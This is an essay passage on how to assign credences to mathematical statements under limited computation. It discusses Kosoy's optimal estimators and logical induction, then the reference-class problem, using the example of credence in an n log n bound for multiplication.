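Kosoy's theory defines the best probability that a reasoner with limited time could give. Let D_k be a distribution over questions of size k, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

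E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where the averages are over questions drawn from D_k and ε(k) is negligible in the same sense as for pseudorandom generators. In other words, no efficient program has a noticeably better Brier score on large questions. Kosoy also studies versions that tolerate larger errors or let the program use a short piece of extra information for each size.

The outputs of such a program behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are calibrated, the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties can be added, and dividing one estimate by another gives a conditional probability. The average squared difference between any two optimal estimators for the same problem is also very small, so the best efficient probability is nearly unique on average.

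Kosoy proves that one kind of optimal estimator exists whenever someone can efficiently generate questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The construction, which resembles training, tries every program up to a certain length on generated examples, picks the one with the lowest squared error, and runs it on a new question.

The guarantee concerns a distribution, which is part of the definition, so a different D_k can have a different optimal estimator. The error is an average, and any particular 600-variable formula is very unlikely to be drawn, so changing the output for that formula from 0.3 to 0.99 would barely change the average. The definition also concerns only the trend in that average as questions grow.

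Limited computing time also cannot by itself determine a credence for one formula, because one of the two one-line programs "print 0" and "print 1" gives the right answer immediately. Kosoy uses a related idea to show that some problems have no optimal estimator without extra information. If all questions of a given size have the same answer, a program could store that answer as a single bit, so any optimal estimator would have to be almost perfect. For some problems, no efficient program is that accurate. An intermediate output such as 0.3 can be optimal only when one program has to answer many different questions.

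### What logical induction guarantees

Logical induction replaces the distribution with sequences of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as daily market prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. Their criterion is that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

One of their examples concerns digits of π so remote that nobody can compute them in time. The nth statement in the sequence is that a certain digit is a 7, and the position of that digit grows extremely fast with n. Suppose that 10% of these statements are true and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market prices, can select a subsequence with a different frequency. The credence P_n(φ_n) in the nth statement on day n then converges to 10%. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

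|P_n(φ_n) − 0.1| < ε for all n > N.

The theorem sets no upper limit on N, so it is consistent with a credence of 90% in any particular statement on any particular day. This is because the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, and a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many days of bad prices. One could replace all the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and still satisfy the criterion.

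Garrabrant and colleagues use sequences to show that the credence in a single statement is reasonable in relation to similar ones. For example, the statement that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to one sequence that varies the input and another that varies the output. A logical inductor must eventually do well on both, much as a multicalibrated predictor must do well on overlapping groups.

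Sensible credences can also have a terrible calibration record. Suppose statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each cluster has its own remote digit of π, and its statements all claim that this digit is even. A credence of ½ is reasonable for each statement. The first ten clusters contain about 1.1 billion statements, 90% of them in the last cluster. If the last cluster's digit is even, at least 90% of the statements given ½ are true. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by judging credences only on statements spaced far enough apart that the answer to one is known before the next comes up.

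### A conjecture without a natural population

Formulas and digits of π belong to large families of similar cases, but many mathematical statements do not. Kosoy is confident that "7614829 is prime" has a meaningful probability but is much less sure about "there are no odd perfect numbers". A bet on the first statement can be settled in a known amount of time, but nobody knows when, if ever, a bet on the second will be settled.

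The best speed for multiplying whole numbers is a recent example. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that takes about n log n steps. For a million digits, n² is a trillion and n log n (to base 2) is about 20 million. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps than n log n, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Harvey wrote in a note the same month that n log n had been widely believed to be the best possible.

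Base rates from other open problems give one estimate of the credence someone should have had in the n log n bound at the start of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by a writer known as djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a quarter of the results people found over the past decade and a fifth of those AI found. If a faster algorithm counts as a counterexample, these figures suggest a credence of about 75% to 80% in the bound. But many open problems are not widely believed conjectures, so they may be the wrong group to compare the bound with.

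A narrower group, settled claims about the minimum number of steps a task needs, gives a lower figure. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers needs about n² steps, but Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method in 1960. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that the usual method for multiplying matrices is not the fastest either. Sorting n items by comparing pairs, however, provably needs about n log n comparisons. This group is so small that choosing different examples can change the figure. Settled claims are also not typical of all such claims, because a new algorithm can refute one, whereas proving one is often beyond known methods.

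The period matters too. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Up to 2025, then, fewer than one of these problems a year was resolved, or less than 0.5% of them in a typical half-year. If a quarter of the results were counterexamples, the chance that a given conjecture would be refuted within six months was about 0.1%. The later figures give 32% × ⅕ ≈ 6%, roughly 50 times as much. Someone who used the historical rate in May 2026 would have had good data about a population that was about to change. (This is partly a forecast of what people and machines will discover, so not all of the uncertainty is logical.)

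### Judging a credence by its reasons

Many Bayesians would say that no population is necessary. They regard a credence as a summary of evidence and judge it by whether the evidence supports it. For n log n, the evidence included decades of failed attempts to find a faster method. But nobody had proved that a faster method was impossible, and a person who was 99.9% sure of the bound could fairly be asked how they had allowed for the lack of a proof.

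Putting a number on such evidence brings back the original difficulty. Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence in the bound and then considers that nobody had found a faster algorithm. If an existing faster algorithm had a 10% chance of escaping notice for so long, the credence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%, compared with only 67% if that chance was 50%. The obvious way to choose between 10% and 50% is to look at how long other improvable algorithms went without improvement, which requires deciding which algorithms are similar. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence does not solve the problem, because one still has to determine which objective considerations should constrain it.

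A Bayesian can reply that judgement is unavoidable and that some reasons are still better than others. That seems right, but relying on judgement makes the credence hard to test. Coherence rules out some combinations of credences but allows a wide range for any one statement. Hájek objects that theories that permit any coherent credence avoid the reference-class problem only by failing to explain why anyone should be guided by those credences.

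The outcome is also a weak test. After October 2026, a credence of 95% in the bound has a Brier penalty of 0.90 and a credence of 60% has one of 0.36. Someone whose 95% credences are well calibrated is still wrong one time in 20, so the result does not show that 95% was unreasonable. It is some evidence for the more cautious person's judgement, since they gave the actual outcome 40% instead of 5%. But a third person who gave the bound 1% for a bad reason would score better than both. To find out whose reasoning is reliable, we would have to compare their credences in many other conjectures, and the result could depend on which conjectures we chose.
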